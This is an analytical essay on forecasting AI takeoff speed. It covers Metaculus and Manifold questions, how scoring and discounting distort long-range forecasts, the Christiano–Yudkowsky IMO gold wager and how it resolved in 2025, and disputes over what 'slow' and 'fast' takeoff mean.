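In casens' *After a (weak) AGI is created* (2021), forecasters directly estimate the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than general AI.

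| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 |
| Median date, general AI | June 2033 | November 2030 |
| Gap between the two median dates | 68 months | 38 months |
| Median time from weak AGI to superintelligence | 33 months | 28 months |

If superintelligence comes no earlier than general AI, the direct question's figures imply a median of at most 28 months from weak to general AI. The subtraction gives 38 months, and it was even further off a year earlier. Over that year, the expected takeoff shrank by two and a half years according to the subtraction, but by only about five months according to the direct question.

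Part of the discrepancy is statistical, as with the AI Futures Project's medians. The groups of forecasters also differ, since only 357 people answered the direct question. Another part comes from the definitions. The general system must be able to assemble a model car, whereas the weakly general one needs no robot (Longterm Wiki reproduces the general system's full definition). Some of the gap between the median dates therefore reflects how long forecasters expect progress in robotics to take.

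For the direct question, Metaculus had a lower quartile of 8 months and an upper quartile of ten years in July 2025. Forecasters gave about 1 per cent to less than a day and 12 per cent to more than fifty years. Most of the probability is thus on what Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff, though he measures from human-level AI, which presumably comes later than weak AGI. The forecast also depends on the end point. In October 2025, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created* (2020) had a median of 21 months for the time to a superintelligent "oracle".

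The start may be hard to date even with written criteria. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of the forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a month earlier. Forecasters had collectively put a 25% probability on its having arrived by then. Either it had arrived and Metaculus had not declared it, or it had not arrived and forecasters needed to remove that probability from the forecast.

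A Manifold question uses looser criteria. It defines fast takeoff as superintelligence within six months of AGI and relies on consensus and signs of disruptive change. One or two signs from a list are enough, and the list includes mass layoffs and solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics. Those could easily also occur in a slow takeoff.

### Rewards that come late or never

Forecasters have little reason to be careful on questions that take a long time to resolve. If someone discounts future rewards by 5 per cent a year, a point earned in 2050 is worth about a third of a point today. When one answer can become known early and the other cannot, discounting also gives forecasters a reason to favour the one that can.

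Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, worked out the effect. Let *p* be what a forecaster really believes about an event, and let *w* be how much more she values a reward when the event happens than one at the deadline. Under a quadratic scoring rule, which would otherwise make honesty her best policy, her best forecast is

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Question 5406 can resolve "yes" at any time, but "no" only in 2050. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a four-year doubling, completed in about 2040. At a 5 per cent discount rate, a reward in 2040 is worth 1.63 times as much to her as the same reward in 2050, so her best forecast is 41 per cent.

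Hoga and Lehmann tested whether real forecasters behave like this by comparing 775 Metaculus questions that had a fixed answer date with 798 in which the event could happen early. When forecasters said 25 per cent, the event happened 23 per cent of the time in the first group and 17 per cent in the second. Events in the second group with a true 70 per cent chance received an average forecast of 79 per cent. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same forecaster's predictions across the two groups and balanced the topics.

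In a limited set of questions with the wording reversed, so that an early event meant "no", forecasts were too low. This fits impatience better than a general tendency to expect dramatic events, which might otherwise explain much the same pattern. Most of these forecasts covered less than a year, and Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger distortion over longer periods. They don't predict the direction of the distortion when either answer can come early, as in question 736.

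Some scoring rules create a similar incentive even for forecasters who aren't impatient. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen consider a site that averages each forecaster's score over the days a question is open. An event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in two weeks; otherwise the question stays open for a year. The first two weeks determine the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The forecast with the best expected score for those two weeks is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74 per cent.

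Another problem with takeoff questions is that some outcomes leave nobody to receive a score. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to a slow takeoff, 20 per cent to no doubling by 2050, and 60 per cent to an abrupt takeoff that kills everyone before output has doubled. If Metaculus would resolve question 736 as "no" in the second outcome, her honest forecast is 20 per cent. But only the first two outcomes can affect her score, and they are equally likely, so a forecast of 50 per cent would maximise her expected score. If Metaculus would annul the question in the second outcome, only a slow takeoff can affect her score, and the forecast that maximises it is close to 100 per cent. The distortion favours slow takeoff because a four-year doubling can settle the question before a catastrophe, while an instant catastrophe would prevent the question from being settled.

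The same applies to the 1 per cent chance that 168 forecasters gave to human extinction within five years of AGI. Someone who said 90 per cent could lose points for being wrong but never gain them for being right. Most forecasters probably try to be honest anyway, so the figure isn't meaningless, but the scoring gives them no incentive to be honest.

### What the remedies cost

Hoga and Lehmann think the best remedy for most purposes is to ask about fixed dates and give out rewards only on those dates. The user RyanBeck (2022) did something similar in *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?*, which covers 2025, 2032 and 2052. Forecasters on both sides of the takeoff debate can then learn something in 2033. But a few separate years can't show whether a four-year doubling came before a one-year doubling. Growth of 3 per cent in 2032 would also be compatible with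 either a sharp takeoff in 2034 or no takeoff.

Conditional questions, such as the one on growth after human-level AI, let forecasters who disagree about when AI will arrive compare their views of its economic effects. But the growth question resolves in 2100, and someone first has to decide whether human-level AI exists. A year of 30 per cent growth could also occur in either a slow or a fast takeoff.

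Readers can also easily overlook the condition. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, her median arrival date is 2050. She then gives AGI only a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of arriving by 2050.

Forecasters can also ask about earlier indicators. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The method can still show which near-term events both sides would treat as evidence, but an indicator is useful only if it is linked to the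 distant outcome, and people often disagree about that link.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose long-term real interest rates as an indicator that also works for people who expect to die. These rates should be high if people expect either rapid growth or a catastrophe, because both weaken the reason to save. An investor who is right can profit as soon as other investors come to agree, without waiting for the event. But high rates alone would not show whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, or whether they expect a slow or a fast takeoff.

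Questions with shorter deadlines resolve sooner but provide weaker evidence. The probability on Manifold of a year of 30 per cent growth before 2027 was 3 per cent. If no such year occurs, the evidence will favour a forecaster who thought it impossible over one who gave it 3 per cent by a factor of only 1.03.

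## The 2021 search for a bet and the Mathematical Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble with distant deadlines in September 2021, when Christiano suggested they look for a bet that would be settled before takeoff was over. He thought Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right. Yudkowsky thought those years had gone even further in his direction than he had expected. Christiano wanted bets about the years up to 2025 on record, so that it would be clearer afterwards whether events had vindicated Yudkowsky.

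### Codex, Nvidia and world growth

Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, looked like a good subject for a bet because it was new and lightly regulated. Christiano predicted that its income would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky had no curve of his own. He thought he would have little reason to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved so much within two that programmers used it everywhere. He thought he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. Christiano replied that they would have to bet on whether income passed some figure, because big jumps in value surprised him more than they did Yudkowsky, but a product's failure to make money did not.

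Yudkowsky then asked how they could tell a smooth rise from a jumpy one. Suppose two products each grow from $10 million to $160 million in income over four years. One doubles every year, while the other stays flat for three years and then grows sixteenfold in the fourth. Measured in doublings, the best year accounts for a quarter of the first product's growth and all of the second's. A bet would need a cut-off between those two shares, and a rule for products whose income never grew.

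Even a good measure of jumpiness might have missed the disagreement. Christiano pointed out that income from Codex could rise smoothly because many programmers would have to adopt it, even if its abilities improved in jumps. OpenAI's choice of release dates could also make steady progress look like jumps. Yudkowsky worried that competition would hold earnings down, and he was reluctant to bet on the future at all.

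Anyone could check a bet on Nvidia's share price. Christiano thought that Nvidia was selling its chips at a tenfold markup and that competitors would erode that markup, so he expected its shares to fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast. He said that readers should be impressed if Christiano named the other companies in advance and then beat the market.

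Christiano proposed a bet involving shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC, but the two men soon found problems with it. A comparison of two companies' shares is noisy, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could decide the bet, and TSMC did not depend much on AI. Christiano had also lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 per cent and Nvidia's rose 70 per cent. They would have learned little about takeoff from a win anyway, since Nvidia's margins could shrink whether or not AI was about to make a sudden leap.

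A bet on world economic growth came closer to their main disagreement. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard because of the regulatory obstacles he had described. He asked to exclude recoveries from a pandemic, and Christiano agreed. But Christiano could win in any year, while Yudkowsky, as Christiano told him, could not win until "doom". Yudkowsky also said that such growth was compatible with his own view, although he would admit that it sounded much more like Christiano's.

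They discussed economic growth again in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano offered to bet, at a probability of 25 per cent, that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Yudkowsky could win early if growth jumped so abruptly that four such years no longer seemed possible, for example if output grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. Christiano found this unsatisfying because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and might apply only just before the end.

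If Yudkowsky had put the chance at 2 per cent, a "yes" would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 12.5, while a "no" would have favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.3. Yudkowsky might also have waited more than twenty years for that "no".

### Preconditions without the conclusion

During the search, each man made a complaint about the other's view that concerned logic more than AI. Yudkowsky objected that the events Christiano expected first could happen in many ways without leading to the events he expected next. He asked whether systems that wrote simple computer games and predicted the shapes of proteins counted as the weaker forerunners in Christiano's story. If they did, the story had already come true and no longer ruled out a sudden leap. Christiano said they did not count.

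Investment raised the same problem. Christiano expected trillions of dollars to go into AI research before the end, leaving few easy gains. Yudkowsky could imagine all that spending and still expect the decisive system to be an odd prototype with little funding. He argued that many people had spent money on travelling machines before the Wright brothers flew, but few had spent it on anything like their aeroplane.

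Yudkowsky and Christiano could have answered this objection by agreeing on a threshold, but the natural thresholds for Christiano were amounts of money. After an hour and a half, Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to keep anyone from suddenly earning a lot, even with a model that could end the world. That left them with no general way to decide whether an advance was a big deal.

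Yudkowsky often said that developments such as AlphaGo had taken people who expected gradual progress by surprise. Christiano replied that anyone who says this has to say something in advance about what they expect. He could accept that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky might have no consequences before the end, but in that case Yudkowsky should not claim that his view had made great predictions.

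Christiano was right that events both he and Yudkowsky expect can't support one view over the other. By the same reasoning, years of ordinary progress would not count against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asked whether anything observable before the end would sound like his view. Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or that there might be a jump in some area people cared about. Neither suggestion became a bet that night.

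### Terms of the Olympiad wager

In November they found a disagreement that would be settled by a set date. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, they get four and a half hours to solve three problems, each worth seven points. The IMO Grand Challenge is an open challenge to AI researchers to build a system that wins a gold medal.

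Yudkowsky gave the challenge at least a 16 per cent chance of being met by 2025. He then noticed that its rules required developers to publish the AI before the contest, so he restated his forecast as a more than 16 per cent chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano first thought that success by 2025 was out of reach. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that contest. He gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions.

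Nobody staked any money. Christiano published the terms in February 2022. He said that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a gold medal, and invited him to name a higher probability if he wanted more credit. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability of a gold medal as exactly 16 per cent. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem. He would earn nothing for a silver or bronze medal, because Christiano thought that more likely, at perhaps 20 per cent.

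Christiano fixed a rule for choosing the hardest problem in advance. The rule normally chose problem 6, but it chose problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024, problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so the rule chose problem 3. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6 that year, but it did not solve problem 3. AlphaProof also took far longer than the contest allows.

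Commenters disagreed about whether Christiano's forecasts, 8 per cent for a gold medal and 4 per cent for the hardest problem, were in the right proportion. One, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, thought that a gold medal should be much likelier than the hardest problem. He argued that in 2015 a specialised program might have solved the five easiest problems without coming close to solving the sixth. Another thought that the hardest problem was the easier target, because it might happen to be an inequality that a computer could solve by brute force. Christiano conceded that this might be right. He put the chance of such an inequality turning up at about 10 per cent, and the chance of a serious attempt solving it at 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these give 5 per cent, which is more than the 4 per cent he had forecast for hard problems of every kind.

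The deadline stayed ambiguous for three years. In the comments on a Manifold question about the wager, one trader argued that a new model should win the wager if it reached gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Christiano replied that he would now judge by the 2025 contest alone.

A comment on Manifold, evidently also his, set out detailed conditions before the contest. The developer had to choose the software and its settings beforehand, and could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the best. The AI could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. Only complete solutions counted, and the system had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. He would have given a 10 per cent chance, instead of 8, if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

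### Gold without problem 6

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that its experimental model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points out of 42, according to a copy of the announcement on the programmer Willison's blog. The threshold for gold was 35. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

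Problem 6 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule selected it as the hardest, and neither system solved it.

| Event, 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | yes, in 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | no figure | no |

Yudkowsky's forecast therefore did better on the medal, but Christiano was right to think that the hardest problem would go unsolved. Christiano's original doubt had been about hard problems, and he had raised his probability of a gold medal because a medal could depend on luck. In the comment on Manifold, he wrote that he had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics that needs a new idea each time, and the contest gave him no reason to change that judgement.

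The wager was about whether an AI would reach gold-medal level. Manifold's question would resolve "yes" as soon as either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that it resolved "yes" with Christiano's confirmation. Christiano's conditions allowed companies to grade their own work if their conclusion looked defensible, which mattered for OpenAI. The mathematician Terence Tao was stricter, observing that extra time, or a team leader who submits only the best of several attempts, can turn a bronze-level performance into gold. He declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed beforehand.

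### The value of one bit

Yudkowsky gave gold a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano gave it 8 per cent, so the gold medal favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 16/8 = 2. That is one bit of evidence, since a bit is a factor of two in the odds. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit.

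Christiano also said in advance how a medal might change his view of takeoff. He might go from a 30 per cent chance of hard takeoff to 50 per cent. That moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so

implied likelihood ratio = (1/1) / (3/7) ≈ 2.3

The figure of 2.3 is close to the ratio of 2 between the two forecasts, which would have raised his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to 46. But the 2.3 compares how likely gold was in futures with a hard takeoff and in futures without one, while the 2 compares two people's guesses about a contest. Combined with his overall 8 per cent forecast for gold, the 2.3 implies that he gave gold a probability of about 13 per cent if takeoff was going to be hard and 6 per cent if it wasn't. If no AI had won gold, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen from 30 per cent to 28.

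His update should also be smaller than that. He had written that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, his view would move in the same direction but less far. This is what happened in July 2025. An update half as strong, measured in bits, would take him from 30 per cent to about 40 per cent.

The ratio of 2 is also uncertain if the whole outcome counts, meaning gold without solving the hardest problem. If every AI that could solve that problem would also win gold, Christiano's figures imply a 4 per cent chance of this outcome. Nobody knows how Yudkowsky would have divided his 16 per cent between gold with and without the hardest problem. If he expected half of the winning systems to solve it, the ratio is still 2. If he expected none to, the ratio is 4. If he expected three quarters to, the ratio is 1 and the result favours neither man.

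Both men also thought gold was unlikely. One commenter had posted an estimate of 30 per cent, nearly twice Yudkowsky's and almost four times Christiano's. An early trader on Manifold reported pushing the price down from 58 per cent to 40, so the market's estimate was higher than both men's from the start. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 per cent. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual position. A person could easily have expected both a slow takeoff and an early gold medal, and the gold result in July 2025 did not count against that combination of views.

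Christiano first wrote that readers who had weighted the two men equally should double Yudkowsky's weight. One reader thought this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano moved the advice to a footnote and agreed it would be reasonable not to update much. The odds had depended on a few hours' preparation. Christiano's first estimate was under 4 per cent, and he doubled it within a week without any news about AI. Had he kept the first estimate, the ratio between the two men's estimates would have been at least 4.

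Christiano later gave two more reasons why his forecast had been low. People tend to overestimate how hard their own field is for machines, and he had been an Olympiad contestant himself. Yudkowsky had also picked the subject on which they disagreed most, which made it more likely that Christiano's estimate for that subject was bad.

### An easy contest with one very hard problem

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that people learned little from the medal about what AI could do. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team.

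| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics and geometry | 5 | solved |
| 2 | geometry | 20 | solved |
| 3 | number theory | 25 | solved |
| 4 | number theory | 15 | solved |
| 5 | algebra | 15 | solved |
| 6 | combinatorics | 50 | not solved |

An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two of medium difficulty and two hard ones. The 2025 Olympiad had only one hard problem, and Chen has rated just two others since 2000 as high as 50. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that its system had solved one rated 30 in an American contest. The five solved problems were therefore no harder than problems AI had solved before, and the sixth was much harder. The scores show only that the new systems' ability was between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale.

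Epoch AI also read the proofs. Anyone who tries the obvious substitutions can solve problem 3, and the models solved it much as people do. On problem 1, a person can explain in one sentence that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same figure, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. The models' reliability impressed Epoch AI. Each system had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in natural language that a computer can't check automatically.

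Luck with the problems had a large effect on who won the wager. Only one other contest since 2000 has had five problems rated 25 or below, so a system that could solve everything up to that level and nothing above it would have solved five problems in only 2 of 26 contests. The threshold for gold is lower in harder years, though, and four complete solutions are sometimes enough. Christiano estimated that an AI good at geometry, inequalities, certain equations and the easiest problems would win gold in 10 to 20 per cent of years without solving any hard combinatorics. If such an AI entered four contests with independent luck, its chance of at least one gold would be between 34 and 59 per cent.

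Epoch AI's argument is about what people learned in July 2025, but the wager was about progress since 2021. Much of the surprise had come earlier, when AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 and general-purpose models began to write proofs. Christiano said before the contest that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He would have had reason to change his mind even if the organisers had set harder problems and he had won the bet. The medal is a poor summary of that evidence because it reduces several years of progress to a yes-or-no result that depended on a single easy contest.

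### Earlier AI or a more abrupt takeoff?

A gold medal by 2025 might be evidence that powerful AI is close without being evidence of how abruptly it will arrive. Christiano said that a medal might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.

His two updates together show how much of the change in his view of takeoff could have come from timelines alone. Suppose the medal is evidence about dates and nothing else. If hard takeoff is equally likely whether AI comes early or late, the medal leaves his 30 per cent where it was. At the other extreme, suppose that every future with transformative AI by 2040 has a hard takeoff. Those futures make up 25 of his 30 percentage points, and the other 5 are spread over the remaining 75 per cent of futures. After the medal,

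P(hard takeoff) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (5/75) = 44 per cent

So even the strongest possible link between early AI and hard takeoff would not have raised his estimate to 50 per cent. His figures were rough, but they suggest he thought a medal would be direct evidence about takeoff.

Timelines had also moved for other reasons by July 2025. Someone already confident that AI would come early could learn little more about timelines from the medal, and so could infer less about takeoff from its effect on timelines. As one commenter observed at the time, the same result would therefore have been stronger evidence in 2022.

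A comment on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, apparently written by Christiano in 2023, treats the medal mainly as a sign of how far AI still is from transforming research. The commenter would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or equivalent progress in algorithms, were not enough to get from Olympiad gold to AI that transforms research, given a similar effort to gather suitable data. At Davidson's average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, that would take six to eight years without help from automation. This is an estimate of how long the transition would take, and progress could still jump abruptly at the end.

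Christiano had listed other limits in 2022. The question tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the outcome could not show whether extrapolation works. Investment in the field had been low, whereas his argument for continuity was about crowded fields. And since theorem proving had little economic value, a medal would be little evidence of how much people will invest in economically valuable AI.

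### A small team, but several winners

Christiano's direct reason for expecting a medal to matter was that it would show that takeoff is limited by "sociological facts and engineering effort" instead of slow, steady scaling. If a few people can develop a major ability whenever someone decides to try, abilities may arrive suddenly. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* gives this view some support, because it describes three people reaching the result in two months. They used general reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, without a formal proof checker.

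That makes the result more surprising than the one Christiano had worried about. He had thought that gold would most likely come from a more traditional theorem prover in a lucky year, and such a program would have had little other use. A method that also works outside mathematics is better evidence about AI as a whole. The two months are less impressive given that the team started from models and computers on which OpenAI had already spent years and a great deal of money.

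The medal also supports Yudkowsky's more modest claim that the future is hard to predict. Christiano had said that he felt entitled to be surprised by a gold medal, and that if it happened, his margins of error were probably too narrow. People who are sure that takeoff will be abrupt have just as much reason to be less confident.

Other features of the result fit the gradual view better, because no project pulled far ahead. Google matched OpenAI's score within days, and the company Harmonic solved the same five problems with formal proofs. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that basically every frontier model has since reached gold on the latest Olympiad.

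The score had also risen in steps. Google's systems earned 28 points in 2024, one point below that year's gold threshold, though they took longer than student contestants are allowed. In the 2022 comments, Christiano had said he would not be too surprised if a developer won bronze one year and silver or gold the next, depending on luck, and if it tried again after a silver "just to be able to say they did it".

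## How the choice of criterion changes which forecasts count as confirmed

Christiano's Olympiad forecast did badly on the medal and well on the hardest problem, so its grade depends on which event a reader counts. Takeoff forecasts have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Someone can consistently give quite different probabilities for "fast takeoff" under different definitions, and people who disagree can each conclude that the same AI model supports their own forecast.

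### Kokotajlo's two probabilities

When Christiano put the chance of soft takeoff at 70 per cent and hard takeoff at 30, Kokotajlo put soft at 30 and hard at 70. Kokotajlo later explained that he had used an intuitive definition. If the test was how quickly world output doubled, he was "more like 85%" for fast takeoff.

If every takeoff that Kokotajlo would call hard is also fast by output, the additional 15 percentage points must come from takeoffs he would call soft, which means he expected about half of his soft takeoffs to fail Christiano's test. Suppose one of these happens, as in his scenario where products reach the market too late for a four-year doubling. Measured by squared error, where zero is perfect, his 85 per cent forecast of a fast takeoff would score 0.02 and his 70 per cent forecast of a hard one would score 0.49, so whether he looked like an excellent forecaster or a poor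 one would depend on which forecast a reader remembered.

Kokotajlo based the higher figure on a comment in which Rob Bensinger tried to describe Yudkowsky's view. Bensinger argued that slow takeoff by the output criterion requires many things to go right in succession. Developers must be able to build AI that can transform the economy before they can build superintelligence, and must choose to do so. That AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years, and superintelligence must not arrive by another route in that time. Businesses must use the AI for a wide variety of large gains, and regulators must let them. If six conditions each had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, slow takeoff would have only a 26 per cent chance. Bensinger thought he had probably got some details wrong, but Yudkowsky appears to have replied "Affirmed".

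The list is a better argument against slow takeoff than for fast takeoff. Its first condition is that output must at some point double within a year, and if that never happens, takeoff isn't fast either. Another participant allowed for this possibility when he revised his guess at Yudkowsky's position to 5 per cent soft, 80 per cent hard and 15 per cent something else. The conditions also depend on one another. A government that welcomes AI in factories will probably welcome it in hospitals, so multiplying separate guesses for each condition could make slow takeoff look less likely than it is.

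### Opposite conclusions from o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that was much better than its predecessors at programming and mathematics. A commentator who writes as Teortaxes quoted Christiano's criterion, pointed out that it defines *slow* takeoff, and said the world was in its early stages.

Kokotajlo replied that recent progress made fast takeoff by that definition look increasingly likely. He thought output would double in a year or less once superintelligence existed. For takeoff to be slow, weaker systems would have to spread through the economy and double its output before superintelligence arrived, and each advance toward superintelligence left them less time to do so.

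Suppose a forecaster thinks weaker AI could complete a four-year doubling of output by 2032, and that superintelligence will make output double within a single year from 2034. She expects a slow takeoff. If she then moves the second date to 2030 because of o3 and leaves the first alone, she now expects a fast takeoff, though she has no new reason to think weaker AI will be less useful. Teortaxes could answer that better models should also bring the first date forward. The disagreement therefore depends on whether deployment speeds up as much as development, and o3's test scores were not evidence about that.

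A third participant thought the world was almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. He used Nvidia's market value as a rough stand-in for the wealth that AI creates. He reckoned takeoff would be slow if that value kept doubling or tripling every year, and fast if it quadrupled. This agrees with the boundary of about 3.2-fold growth in the simple model where AI substitutes for people. However, he said the measure was certainly wrong and his arithmetic probably was too. He also suspected that a really fast takeoff would never show up in GDP, because the statistic would be obsolete before anyone collected the data.

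### The argument over the word "slow"

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "takeoff speed" to mean different things. A reader of Dourado's *Heretical Thoughts on AI* had assumed it meant how fast capability grows around human level. After someone explained Christiano's definition, the reader still thought capability growth mattered more for safety and asked whether it had another name.

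In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon complains that people had kept using the misleading word for seven years. Besides "smooth" and "sharp", he would accept "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history and which people are less likely to mishear as "short". He would also accept "continuous" and "discontinuous", but didn't expect people to keep using such long words. He offered to bet that the confusion would have real consequences, if someone could find a way to settle the bet.

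*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that when the curves for a "slow" and a "fast" takeoff are drawn on the same axes, the slow one is higher at every point. Christiano's original essay had a heading to the same effect, "Slower takeoff means faster progress". In his commentary, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect slow takeoff usually think it will be longer from now before AI has large effects.

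Each of them is right about a different comparison. If two takeoffs both end in 2035, the gradual one has the larger effects in 2032. If the abrupt one ends in 2028 and the gradual one in 2035, the abrupt one has the larger effects from 2028 on. Many people who expect an abrupt takeoff don't accept the 2035 end date assumed in the first comparison.

None of the replacements satisfied everyone. One researcher wanted a term for duration, since a smooth takeoff can still be short. Raemon suggested "short takeoff" and "long takeoff", but others found them too similar to "short timelines" and "long timelines", which refer to how soon powerful AI will arrive. Another reader proposed stating the unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff", which has the advantage of making forecasters commit to a timescale.

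Another objection to "smooth" was that it now makes people think of scaling laws and steady improvements to chatbots. These are poor evidence for the kind of takeoff Christiano described, since a company may be able to improve its models faster than the economy can absorb them. Smooth progress in capabilities could then lead to abrupt economic change. A later reviewer of Raemon's post wanted a name closer to the prediction, such as "slow doubling before faster doubling", which is much longer than "slow takeoff" but harder to mistake for a claim about benchmarks.

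### Who says they were right

One participant in the argument about terms thought the terms hardly mattered any more, because the slow takeoff view had largely won the debate. Another replied that the fast side had never expected a jump before AI could do AI research and improve itself. He was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but was prepared to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail, since AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value. The claim that slow takeoff had largely won relies on the trend in capabilities, while the bet against Christiano's predictions relies on world output.

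In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence that put a village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other. In what appears to be his own comment, he concedes a point on the milestone criterion, agreeing that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently the first level to apparently the second. Critics count this against his whole picture of takeoff. A defender answers that the essay was about how similar human minds are, and that the small design differences between today's best and third-best models fit it well. The defender adds that the real test of the forecast is how fast AI advances once it approaches superintelligence, which hasn't happened yet.

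People in the same discussion disagreed about whether takeoff had begun. One said it had not, because neither of Christiano's doublings had happened and AI had no visible effect on world output. Another said it had, because software already made programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first answered that if takeoff had begun, it was the kind Christiano would call fast, since the world was clearly not transformed yet. On this argument, an early start date for takeoff is evidence against slow takeoff.

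A more recent forum essay argues on economic grounds that Yudkowsky was right. Its author thinks that people in 2021, shown today's AI programming agents and told that any business could buy them, would have expected a far bigger effect on the economy. A commenter replied that AI companies already had revenue equal to about 0.4 per cent of American output, which the commenter thought was more than Yudkowsky's view implied. Christiano had apparently expected AI revenue to pass $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world. The commenter no longer expected that, but thought revenue would probably pass $1 trillion by then, which is closer to Christiano's view on a logarithmic scale. Both the essay and the reply could be correct, because the essay compares AI's economic effects with its abilities, while the reply compares AI's revenue with Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts.

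Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made statements that can be quoted in support of competing views of takeoff. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises his 2025 claim that "the takeoff has started", which he based partly on AI agents that do real cognitive work and partly on a cycle in which AI's economic value pays for more data centres. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) reports that in February he called progress inside the leading companies faster than he had anticipated. In an August interview, according to CTech, he said he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4, with software businesses "up for grabs right away". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* adds that he thought the industry, himself included, had been too ambitious on timelines.

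The February and August remarks are consistent if the first is about capability and the second is about the economy. On that reading, models improve faster than expected and businesses change more slowly. This combination is the most likely to produce both a smooth capability curve and a fast takeoff as measured by economic output.

Others argue over whether there will be a takeoff at all. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post debated in May 2026, treats growth in AI revenue as evidence that the sceptics were wrong. One reader objected that the same revenue would also be consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful products that never lead to human-level AI. Anthropic's revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, and growing at that rate for six more years would take it to 24 times present world output. The reader added that a sandwich chain, which nobody expects to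 invent general intelligence, would also eventually outgrow the present American economy if it grew by 15 per cent a year.

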